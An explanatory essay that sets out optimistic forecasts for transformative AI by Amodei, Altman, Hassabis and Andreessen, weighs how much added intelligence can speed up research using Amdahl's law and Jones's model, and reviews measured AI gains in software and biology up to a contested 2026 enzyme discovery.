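# Optimistic scenarios for the benefits of transformative AI, and whether safety and interpretability must come first

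## What do the optimistic scenarios promise, and on what conditions?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The industrial revolution moved most workers in the countries it reached from farms to factories, and later to offices. AI that carried out most of the world's scientific research would have an effect on that scale. Since 2023, several heads of AI companies and at least one prominent investor have published accounts of the benefits such AI could bring. They describe an end to most diseases, fast growth in poor countries, and energy and expertise so cheap that nobody needs to ration them. They differ much more on the conditions for these benefits than on the benefits themselves.

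Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, defines it more broadly, as getting AI to act on what people "collectively really want over the long-term". He gives social media feeds as an example of failure, because their algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling but do so by serving short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. The feeds might pass a narrower standard that considered only the developer's intentions, since the company wanted people to keep scrolling.

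Interpretability is research that explains what an AI model does by examining its internal workings, not only its outputs. A modern model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that programmers write line by line. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the model performs well, and nobody knows in advance what each value contributes. If a court used AI to help with its decisions, for example, researchers could look inside the model for a bias that a sample of its past advice might not reveal.

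Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Part of the loop is already running, though, and Altman called its 2025 stage "larval". Tom's Hardware, citing the same publication, reports that Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the code the company merges into its production codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That figure covers writing code, not deciding which research to pursue.

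### Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

The most detailed of the optimistic accounts is an essay of October 2024 by Anthropic's chief executive. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks what the world could look like some years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to the more common "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which he finds imprecise. He defines powerful AI by these properties:

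- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including video, mouse, keyboard and internet, and so can order materials or direct people in a laboratory.
- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification where it needs to, as a good employee would.
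- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join forces on one.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One million copies working at 10 times human speed would do as much desk work as 10 million people, and at 100 times human speed as much as 100 million. This holds only for work that a computer can do at its own pace. Amodei notes that the copies may have to wait for the physical world or for slower software, and he devotes part of the essay to the limits on what intelligence can speed up.

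The essay covers five fields, and over the first four of them his confidence falls.

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and health into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". His list of results includes reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer, cures for most genetic disease, the prevention of Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that he has no rigorous method for making the list and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong, but he is much more confident about the speed-up itself. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, though he is very sceptical of 100 years in one, because experiments and new equipment take time and often need several attempts.

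Amodei expects the same acceleration in neuroscience and mental health, for the same reasons, and guesses that it would bring cures for most mental illness. He hedges these predictions more heavily. He has worked in both biology and neuroscience, but his neuroscience work was building probes to study small groups of neurons, and he does not claim expertise in psychiatric disease. He is hopeful but "very uncertain" about conditions that seem to lie in the brain's structure, such as psychopathy.

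Amodei says he is less confident about the third area, economic development. Intelligence clearly helps with inventing technology, but corruption, weak institutions and people's own choices can hold back an economy. He is most hopeful about getting new treatments to people, and thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He calls growth of 20% a year in the developing world a "dream scenario" that will not happen by default.

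On peace and governance, he sees no strong reason to believe that AI will by its nature advance democracy. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and autocrats would benefit from better propaganda and surveillance. He thinks the victory of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely" without great effort. His limited optimism depends on a strategy in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI, turns it into military superiority, and offers a share of the benefits to countries that support the coalition. He thinks AI might also favour democracy within countries, but only if democracies control the most powerful AI.

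Amodei writes least about the last field, work and meaning, which he attributes to a lack of clear answers. He is fairly relaxed about meaning, since people already enjoy many things that others do better, but he worries more about income. For some time people would still earn a living from the parts of a job that AI does badly or expensively, but in the long run he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that the present economic system "will no longer make sense". He mentions a universal basic income as a possible, though probably small, part of an answer.

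Readers therefore can't assume that Amodei is as confident in the other chapters as he is in the one on biology. Citing him for the view that AI will spread democracy misreads the essay.

The essay is also conditional. Amodei describes a world in which "everything goes right", and his 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives. In 2024 he thought that could happen as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. If it did arrive in 2026, the world he describes would follow between 2031 and 2036. Semafor reports that he wrote in his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers that powerful AI could be two years away, which would move those dates to between 2033 and 2038.

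Amodei assumes, among other things, that AI is aligned. An aligned AI, he writes, would not want to break laws or harm people to go faster, and with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". He calls the risks the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future, but he does not argue in this essay for any particular order of work. He mentions interpretability as a tool for studying the brain and as a way to check AI in the courts for bias, but never as a precondition for the medical gains. Because he assumes the safety problem is solved, the essay is weak evidence on whether safety has to come first, though it is good evidence of what one well-informed developer hopes for.

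### Other optimistic statements

Three other authors make promises of similar size. Marc Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist, champions technology in general in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Altman (2024) published his forecast, *The Intelligence Age*, a few weeks before Amodei's essay and followed it with *The Gentle Singularity* nine months later. His subject is "superintelligence", meaning AI that goes well beyond human ability. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for an AI model that predicts the structure of proteins. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* summarises the television interview in which he gave his view in April 2025.

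| Statement | Claim | Time allowed | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, October 2023 | AI is a universal problem solver; with it, technology makes everyone rich and prevents deaths from many common causes | None given | Free markets, and no slowing of AI |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence and shared prosperity | Possibly "a few thousand days" to superintelligence; a couple of decades for feats that would once have seemed like magic | Cheap computing power, broad distribution of the benefits, care with the risks |
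| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, and cures for most mental illness; with less confidence, growth and better government | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Everything goes right, alignment included; democracies hold the lead |
| Hassabis, April 2025, as reported by CBS News | An end to disease; "radical abundance" | About a decade | Safety limits built into AI; coordination among leading companies and countries |
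| Altman, June 2025 | Abundant intelligence and energy, much faster science | The 2030s | Alignment solved, then cheap and wide access; good governance |

The dates in these forecasts are imprecise. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away* (Morris, 2024) highlights Altman's vague phrase "a few thousand days". Counted from the day of his post, two thousand days end in March 2030 and three thousand in December 2032, and Altman offered this timing only as a possibility. Hassabis's ten-year forecast for the end of disease is similarly tentative. Two days after the broadcast, he wrote on social media that AI could "perhaps one day even solve all disease", a post that ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* reproduces under a far more definite headline. His firmest figure in the interview is for drug design, which is only one step toward ending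 a disease. He says designing a drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that the time might fall to months or even weeks.

Altman's title refers to the "singularity", an older idea of a point at which technology exceeds human abilities and change becomes very fast. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the term in a 2005 book that predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Neither Altman nor Amodei expects a sudden break. Amodei rejects the idea that AI could transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. Altman thinks the singularity "happens bit by bit" and will feel manageable to those living through it, though his examples of what might follow by 2035 include the start of space colonisation.

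Altman and Andreessen largely agree on what drives progress. Both name intelligence and energy as the two basic resources, and both use the phrase "too cheap to meter". They disagree about who gets the benefit. Andreessen relies on markets, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces and the other 98% reaches society. Altman is less sure that this happens by itself. In the 2024 post, which Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) discusses alongside Andreessen's manifesto, he warns that without enough infrastructure AI would become a scarce resource that people fight wars over and that mainly serves the rich.

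They disagree even more sharply about safety. In 2025, Altman proposed solving the alignment problem first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Andreessen wants no such step. He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names for what he sees as a campaign against technology. He also argues that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". His argument holds only if AI developed without delay works as hoped and does no comparable harm, and the manifesto offers little support for either assumption beyond technology's past record.

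All four men stand to gain if people believe their forecasts. When Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI was reportedly raising more than $6 billion, and VentureBeat noted that some readers linked the essay to the fundraising. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic, a start-up that, in the words of Fortune, "wants to solve all disease with AI". Amodei says that Anthropic had written so little about AI's benefits partly to avoid sounding like a propagandist. These interests don't make the forecasts false, but they are a reason to check them against evidence from people who are not selling the product.

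### Possible, soon, and safe first

The statements above tend to mix three separate questions: whether the gains are possible, how soon they could come, and whether safety must come first.

What is possible depends on the field. Research may be able to cure most cancers but not find a reliable way to produce 20% economic growth, even with smarter machines. Amodei's confidence, which declines from field to field, roughly reflects this difference.

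The wait for AI's benefits includes the years until powerful AI exists and the years from then until people feel the benefit. Altman's few thousand days cover the first period, Amodei's 5 to 10 years cover the second, and Hassabis's decade covers both. AI itself has progressed quickly. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Someone could accept that pace, and accept that every item on his medical list is achievable, but still expect the list to take fifty years because clinical trials, factories and governments do not speed up to match.

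Putting safety first can mean several things. Altman places alignment before wide access to superintelligence, but not necessarily before building it. Hassabis asks companies to build safety limits into their systems as they develop them. Anthropic wants the world to have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions can keep up, Scientific American reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Even alignment might not be enough. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI-driven change would force decisions on issues such as the rights of digital beings far faster than human institutions normally make them, and that many of these decisions would not go well by default. Andreessen would accept none of these delays, although his hopes for medicine are no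 greater than those of Hassabis.

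## How much does more intelligence speed up progress?

Every optimistic forecast depends on an assumption about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task goes when people apply more intelligence to it and everything else stays fixed. Millions of fast AI researchers could deliver most of the promised gains within a few years if the returns are high, but would spend most of that time waiting for experiments, buildings and permits if the returns are low.

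Amodei takes the idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. He asks what a task requires besides intelligence, and which of those things runs short when intelligence is plentiful. He expects the answer to vary by task. He rejects the view that smarter-than-human AI would add very little, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster, especially if they could direct work in the real world as well as analyse it.

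### Five limits, and ways round them

Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- The speed of the outside world. Experiments on animals can take months or longer, because the animals grow and age no faster for a cleverer scientist.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. When three bodies move under one another's gravity, small errors in measurement grow exponentially. Even an enormous increase in computing power would let people predict the motion only slightly further ahead.
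- Constraints from humans. Nuclear power works, but Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced its impact.
- Physical laws. Nothing can travel faster than light.

He expects all of these factors to hold intelligence back at first, but all except the physical laws to loosen over time as AI increasingly finds ways around them. AI might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals. It might also help build the bigger accelerator or improve the clinical trial system.

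This is plausible, but finding a way around a limit also takes time. People have to build the accelerator, and check the new laboratory method against the old one before relying on it. If those steps take five years, the faster research they allow starts only halfway through a ten-year forecast.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer science shows how much the slow steps matter. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

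S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

A 12-year project might involve 3 years of thinking and 9 years of experiments, construction and approvals. The fraction spent thinking, p, is then 0.25. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the overall speedup, S, is 1 / (0.75 + 0.0025), or about 1.33, and the project still takes about 9 years. The thinking now takes only 11 days, so making it infinitely fast would save just another 11 days.

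The compressed 21st century means a speed-up of about ten times, so the 12-year project would have to finish in 1.2 years. Even if AI made the thinking instant, it would also have to remove nearly eight of the nine years of other work.

More intelligence might remove some of the slow steps. Amdahl's law assumes the steps stay the same, but a clever researcher can change them. Suppose a project includes nine years of experiments, in three rounds of three years each, and the first two rounds fail. An AI that picked the right experiment at the start would save six years. Amodei suggests a milder version in a footnote, where AI designs better experiments and learns more from the first round, so the second can focus on the key questions. If AI both picked the right experiment and invented a method that gave an answer in one year instead of three, the project would take about a year.

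| What changes | Time for one project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 years | 1 |
| Thinking becomes 100 times faster | About 9 years | 1.3 |
| AI also avoids the two failed rounds | About 3 years | 4 |
| AI also cuts the remaining round from three years to one | About 1 year | Nearly 12 |
| Thinking becomes 100 times faster and ten such projects run at once | About 9 years each | 1.3 each, with ten results instead of one |

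These numbers are only an illustration, but most of the gain in them comes from better choices and methods, and little from raw speed. It is uncertain whether AI can choose that well, because some experiments fail for reasons nobody could have known without running them. Faster preparation would help more modestly. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that researchers who can survey the literature and process data in days instead of weeks can try more ideas and abandon dead ends sooner.

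Running ten projects in parallel produces ten results instead of one, but each result still takes nine years. That is a large gain for a world that needs treatments for ten diseases, though it doesn't shorten the wait for a patient who needs one of them. Parallel work also requires ten times the laboratories, equipment and volunteers, which AI cannot supply just by thinking.

More intelligence helps even less when each discovery depends on the one before. Ten 12-year projects done in sequence take 120 years, and would still take about 90 with faster thinking alone. A team can shorten a project by running several attempts at once, but only if no attempt needs to learn from another. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how many discoveries are independent. Amodei thinks many discoveries in biology are independent, perhaps most.

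### Why the range of tasks matters

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) extends this reasoning to a research budget in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, a laboratory divides its money between people and machines, and each does a share of the tasks. About two thirds of research spending goes to people, and the other third goes to machines, buildings and materials.

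If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives only 1.5 times for the same third, because it leaves out the extra people the laboratory could hire for the remaining tasks with the money it saves. If AI could improve only half of the non-human inputs, while telescopes and particle accelerators stayed as they are, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

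The gain is much larger when AI takes over work that people do now. Infinitely productive AI would make research at most 4 times as fast if it automated a quarter of human research tasks, and at most 225 times as fast if it automated 90% of them. Jones calculates that for a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to automate roughly half of these tasks, however good it was at them. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI could automate more than half of the tasks in those fields while automating far less than half in drug development.

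All these figures assume that slow steps limit overall progress as strongly as they do in Amdahl's law. Jones bases this assumption on earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found about this level in the typical one. But that work compared teams of people, and machines might combine differently. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but that understanding in his own field, economics, has not improved at anything like that rate.

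### Is the forecast too bold or too tame?

In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human imperfections and existing institutions and laws limit it more than Amodei believes. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* gives American health care and defence procurement as examples of such constraints. People have had creative ideas for reforming both for decades, but the political will is missing, and more intelligence may not supply it.

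Amodei already counts human constraints among his five factors, so he and Cowen disagree about how much weight to give them, and neither puts a number on it. In the 12-year project, it would matter a great deal whether permits and negotiations took one or six of the nine slow years, and whether governments were willing to speed them up.

Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue more broadly for caution in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They argue that production needs both intelligence and physical inputs, so adding intelligence alone brings smaller and smaller gains. They point out that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that cognitive ability declines slightly among the very highest earners. They add that computers became much cheaper but contributed only moderately to economic growth.

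Evidence about IQ only weakly supports a forecast about AI. People differ from one another far less than millions of fast AI copies would differ from a human research team, and earnings depend on many things besides intelligence. The history of computers is more relevant because it concerns machines, but past computers could not plan a research project or direct the people carrying it out.

Other readers find the forecast too cautious. Commenters on an online forum about AI risk asked why AI would stop near the level of the best humans. They noted that Amodei seems to imagine roughly the same million geniuses throughout the 5 to 10 years, although AI could become far smarter and more numerous in that time. Such systems might build robots that run experiments much faster than people, or multiply the world's supply of energy and computing power. Some also argued that human brains vary widely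 in ability although all run on about 20 watts, so any ceiling on useful intelligence probably lies well above the smartest person.

Amodei replies in the essay's tenth footnote that powerful AI will probably help create even more powerful AI, but he expects the effect to be smaller than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but other factors would then determine the pace of science. In another footnote, he argues that a tame scenario is good for society because the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb "without extreme turbulence". This is a reason to prefer slower change, but it doesn't settle whether faster change is possible.

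Jones's equations partly support the tenth footnote. If AI takes over a quarter of human research tasks and machines become 100 times as productive, research goes about 3.4 times as fast. Infinitely productive machines raise that only to 4 times, so going from genius to something far beyond genius would hardly speed up research further.

The critics, however, expect smarter AI to take over more of the tasks, including the physical ones, which would raise the ceiling steeply. Amodei's own claim that intelligence can be used to get around its limits lends some support to this view. So the disagreement is mostly about how soon AI could do or replace the slow physical steps, which the footnote does not settle.

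### What the measurements show so far

Most measurements of AI's effect on research speed come from software and AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of AI, paid experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second study, which began that August, ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but the margins of error included no effect.

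METR believes the second study understates the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. The experiment therefore missed many cases where AI helps most. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took. AI has improved a lot since then, so neither study is a good guide to the tools of late 2026.

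Surveys give larger estimates. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own gains in the past. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times in April 2026. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider that figure very likely to be an overestimate. METR (2026) also reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic and found that its staff survey offered little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

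Gains measured in code are larger still, and harder to interpret. The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Discussing this figure, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that if every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and review, faster coding can raise output only so far. An engineer who used to spend half the day coding could then at most double their output.

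An eightfold rise suggests that the engineers' work itself has changed, perhaps because they now write code for ideas that once took too much work to try. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives a similar warning about its own estimates of engineers' output. Without AI, engineers would have built less or something different, so the time they would need to reproduce the same code by hand is more than the time AI has saved them.

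The "too tame" objection depends on AI research speeding itself up, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close that is. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for comparing AI models, and estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate without more people or computing power, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point.

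The observed gain is lower. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, so the reported fourfold gain, even if accurate, would amount to only 9% per point. On these numbers, AI was speeding up AI research, but not enough for the process to sustain itself. The economists stress that their data are poor and that the gain per point has probably been rising.

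*TasteVal* (2026) adds a calculation about "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. If AI directed every experiment in a laboratory and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself if gaining one point on the index were worth about as much as adding a fifth more AI researchers. That is well within the range of existing estimates. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only on the more favourable estimates, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. As in Jones's model, a small amount of remaining human work could decide the outcome.

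Better evidence could help decide among the three views. If Cowen is right, whole projects will take nearly as long as before even when AI makes their tasks many times faster. If the critics who find the forecast too cautious are right, each additional point of capability will speed up research more than the last, and the gains will spread from code to physical experiments. Amodei's position implies that the gain from each point will eventually shrink, but only after AI has made research several times faster.

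Companies hold much of the data needed to check this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they regularly ask researchers how much time AI saves on each type of task and compare the answers across teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If twice the researchers would add little without more computing power, then experiments are the bottleneck and would soon limit what extra AI researchers could add. A more expensive test would randomly vary the number of researchers and the amount of computing power each team gets.

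Even good data from AI companies would not settle how much AI speeds up other sciences. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate progress in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, while messier fields move slowly. Evidence from those fields is thinner and often concerns the direction of research more than its speed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Hill and Stein on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They found that after its release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins with known structures.

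## Could AI bring a century of biological discovery in ten years?

Amodei is confident about biology because he thinks that most progress in the field follows from a few new tools and techniques, and that these are rare because very able researchers are rare. If so, millions of AI researchers could develop them much more often.

### The argument from the rate of discovery

The argument has six steps:

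1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. Examples are CRISPR, which edits genes in living organisms, genome sequencing, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a disease.
2. A very small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once. This suggests that they depend on skill, and less on lengthy experiments.
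3. Many of them could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.
4. The successful projects are often small ones that few people believed in, so ingenuity seems to matter more than money.
5. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time.
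6. Many more talented researchers could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

The figures in the first step are rough estimates, and Amodei does not say how he would count either. Suppose they are right, and tools account for exactly half of progress. If AI made only that half go ten times as fast, biology as a whole would go 5.5 times as fast and make 55 years of progress in ten years. That is near the bottom of his range, and a full century would require the other half to speed up too.

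Amodei expects that it would, because everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the tools, but it can follow slowly. Researchers have had to keep improving CRISPR so that it reaches the right cells and makes fewer wrong edits. Sequencing the first complete human genome cost roughly $3 billion, and sequencing one now costs a few hundred dollars, a fall that OpenAI puts at seven orders of magnitude. Sequencing became an everyday tool through two decades of many engineering improvements, each of which somebody had to build and test.

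Talent is only one possible explanation for the small number of discoverers. Famous laboratories attract money, equipment and good students, so one success can lead to another even without unusual talent. Amodei also mentions that discoveries are often delayed for years because other scientists don't support them, and gives mRNA vaccines as an example. In that case somebody already had the idea, and more ideas of the same quality would not have helped unless people were also more willing to fund them.

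CRISPR's 25-year delay is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it is weaker than it looks because a cleverer scientist in 1987 could have saved only some of those years. That year, researchers in Japan noticed strange repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA and did not know what they were for. In 2005, three groups reported that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, which suggested an immune system. An experiment confirmed this in 2007, and in 2012 researchers showed that they could program the system to cut DNA at a place of their choice. Nobody could have matched the sequences to viruses until scientists had sequenced enough viruses, so CRISPR depended on sequencing, another tool on Amodei's list.

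The delay also looks more avoidable in hindsight than it was. A biologist looking for the next great tool in 1990 would have seen a huge number of unexplained patterns in DNA, with no way to tell which one mattered. AI could help because a million copies could investigate a million patterns, though someone would still have to test the promising ones in a laboratory.

A large speed-up is still plausible, because discoveries sometimes go unnoticed in existing knowledge and AI that reads everything should find more of them. But the argument gives no reason to expect a tenfold increase rather than a threefold or thirtyfold one.

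### Data-analysis tools and the "virtual biologist"

Many biologists doubt that AI can speed up discovery this much, because they think it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei calls this the most common misunderstanding of his view, because he is writing about a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything biologists do.

AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changes in them would affect processes in the cell. IBM reports that it beat existing tools on 22 of 24 tests of these predictions. It is a tool in the ordinary sense, since a biologist still decides which change to examine and what to do with the result.

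According to Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research*, one user gave Stanford's Biomni more than 450 files of glucose readings, food records and activity data, and asked it to find interesting hypotheses. Biomni finished in 40 minutes what its senior developer estimates would take a person 60 hours or more. By that estimate, it did the analysis at least 90 times faster, but collecting the data from people wearing glucose monitors took as long as before.

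A virtual biologist would also decide which data to collect. It would choose the question, design the experiment, and direct robots or people to carry it out, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. It would then interpret the result, plan the next experiment and invent better methods where existing ones were too crude. This answers the complaint about data, at least in principle, because such an AI could produce the data it needed, though it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

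AI can also save time between experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute are using agents based on Claude for analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can stretch a research project into years. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a small example in which Claude read the raw measurements of a chemical sample and wrote a report within 25 minutes. The laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. Most of that time was probably waiting, since the laboratory's staff spend only about two minutes of hands-on work on each spectrum of this kind.

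### What AI has found in the laboratory

AI's rapid progress in mathematics is a poor guide to its prospects in biology. Anthropic reports that by August 2026, AI agents were solving several Erdős problems a month, questions that had stood open for decades. But Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that a mathematical system can check its candidate solutions with almost no effort, often as soon as it produces them. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and they provide only part of the information researchers want. Laboratories have confirmed some findings produced by AI systems, but Zitnik considers the evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, still often anecdotal.

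Google's Co-Scientist has some of the most detailed results. Its AI agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues first used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer (*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2025). Cancer specialists chose five drugs to test from its 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three worked against leukaemia cells in a dish. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatments.

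The researchers then set a harder task by asking for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts again chose which to test, and one of the three worked. This drug, KIRA6, was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed a higher dose than the comparison cells did, so the drug would harm other cells before it affected those lines.

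Co-Scientist also proposed three new targets for treating liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver). Drugs aimed at two of them reduced the scarring in organoids, small clumps of human tissue grown in the laboratory. In a third project, researchers asked the system to explain how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the pieces use the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts, which matched a discovery that another team had made but not yet published.

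The bacterial result is impressive, but the researchers had picked a question they knew had an answer. A scientist starting a new project doesn't know that. Experts also guided the system in all three projects, so the success rates reflect the work of people and AI together. Three drugs out of five is hard to judge without knowing how many the same specialists would have found without the AI.

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, covered more of the cycle. It looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It suggested helping certain retinal cells clear away waste, and proposed using a class of drugs called ROCK inhibitors to do this (*Robin*, 2025). People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and suggested what to try next. Ripasudil was the most effective drug tested. Other researchers had already suggested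 ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease but, as far as FutureHouse knows, not for the dry form.

Some readers called the idea obvious in retrospect. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that the team does not regard it as a bold leap like those AI has made in board games. An idea that looks obvious afterwards but that nobody had proposed is good evidence for one of Amodei's premises, that useful connections lie unnoticed in the published literature. Robin's analysis relied heavily on carefully written instructions from experts, and Nature Asia notes that the treatment still needs preclinical and clinical testing.

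Automated laboratories are meant to run experiments without people. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast. It uses formal logic to find patterns in about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, and a language model to turn the resulting ideas into instructions for robots. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* reports that the system generated 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. The researchers tested selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids and found, among other results, that a related compound partly protects yeast from formic acid. People still did some of the physical work, and yeast is far easier to study than a human disease.

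Protein design produced the strongest quantitative results of 2026. In August, Anthropic reported that two Claude models had designed "binders", small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, for 14 of 15 targets. Outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them (about 27%) bound, compared with a usual rate of 10 to 15%. Claude ran existing specialist software in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, while people did little more than approve access and order the finished designs. A specialist has historically needed weeks or months per target.

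This is strong evidence that AI can do one narrow stage of the work faster and better than most experts. But most of the targets were standard benchmarks, none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein worked, and the laboratory tests still take weeks. Anthropic says that small binders are not a standard form of medicine and that a strong binder is only the first step towards a drug.

The 2026 result closest to the discoveries in Amodei's argument is ART, an enzyme system Anthropic announced in September. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual versions of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a CRISPR-like repeating pattern beside the gene for one such enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but that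 Claude seemed to be the first to recognise the wider system.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed this. He told CNN that his unpublished work describes the same system and that he had shared it with Claude in private conversations. He also said he suspected that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested, according to the CNN story, which Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*

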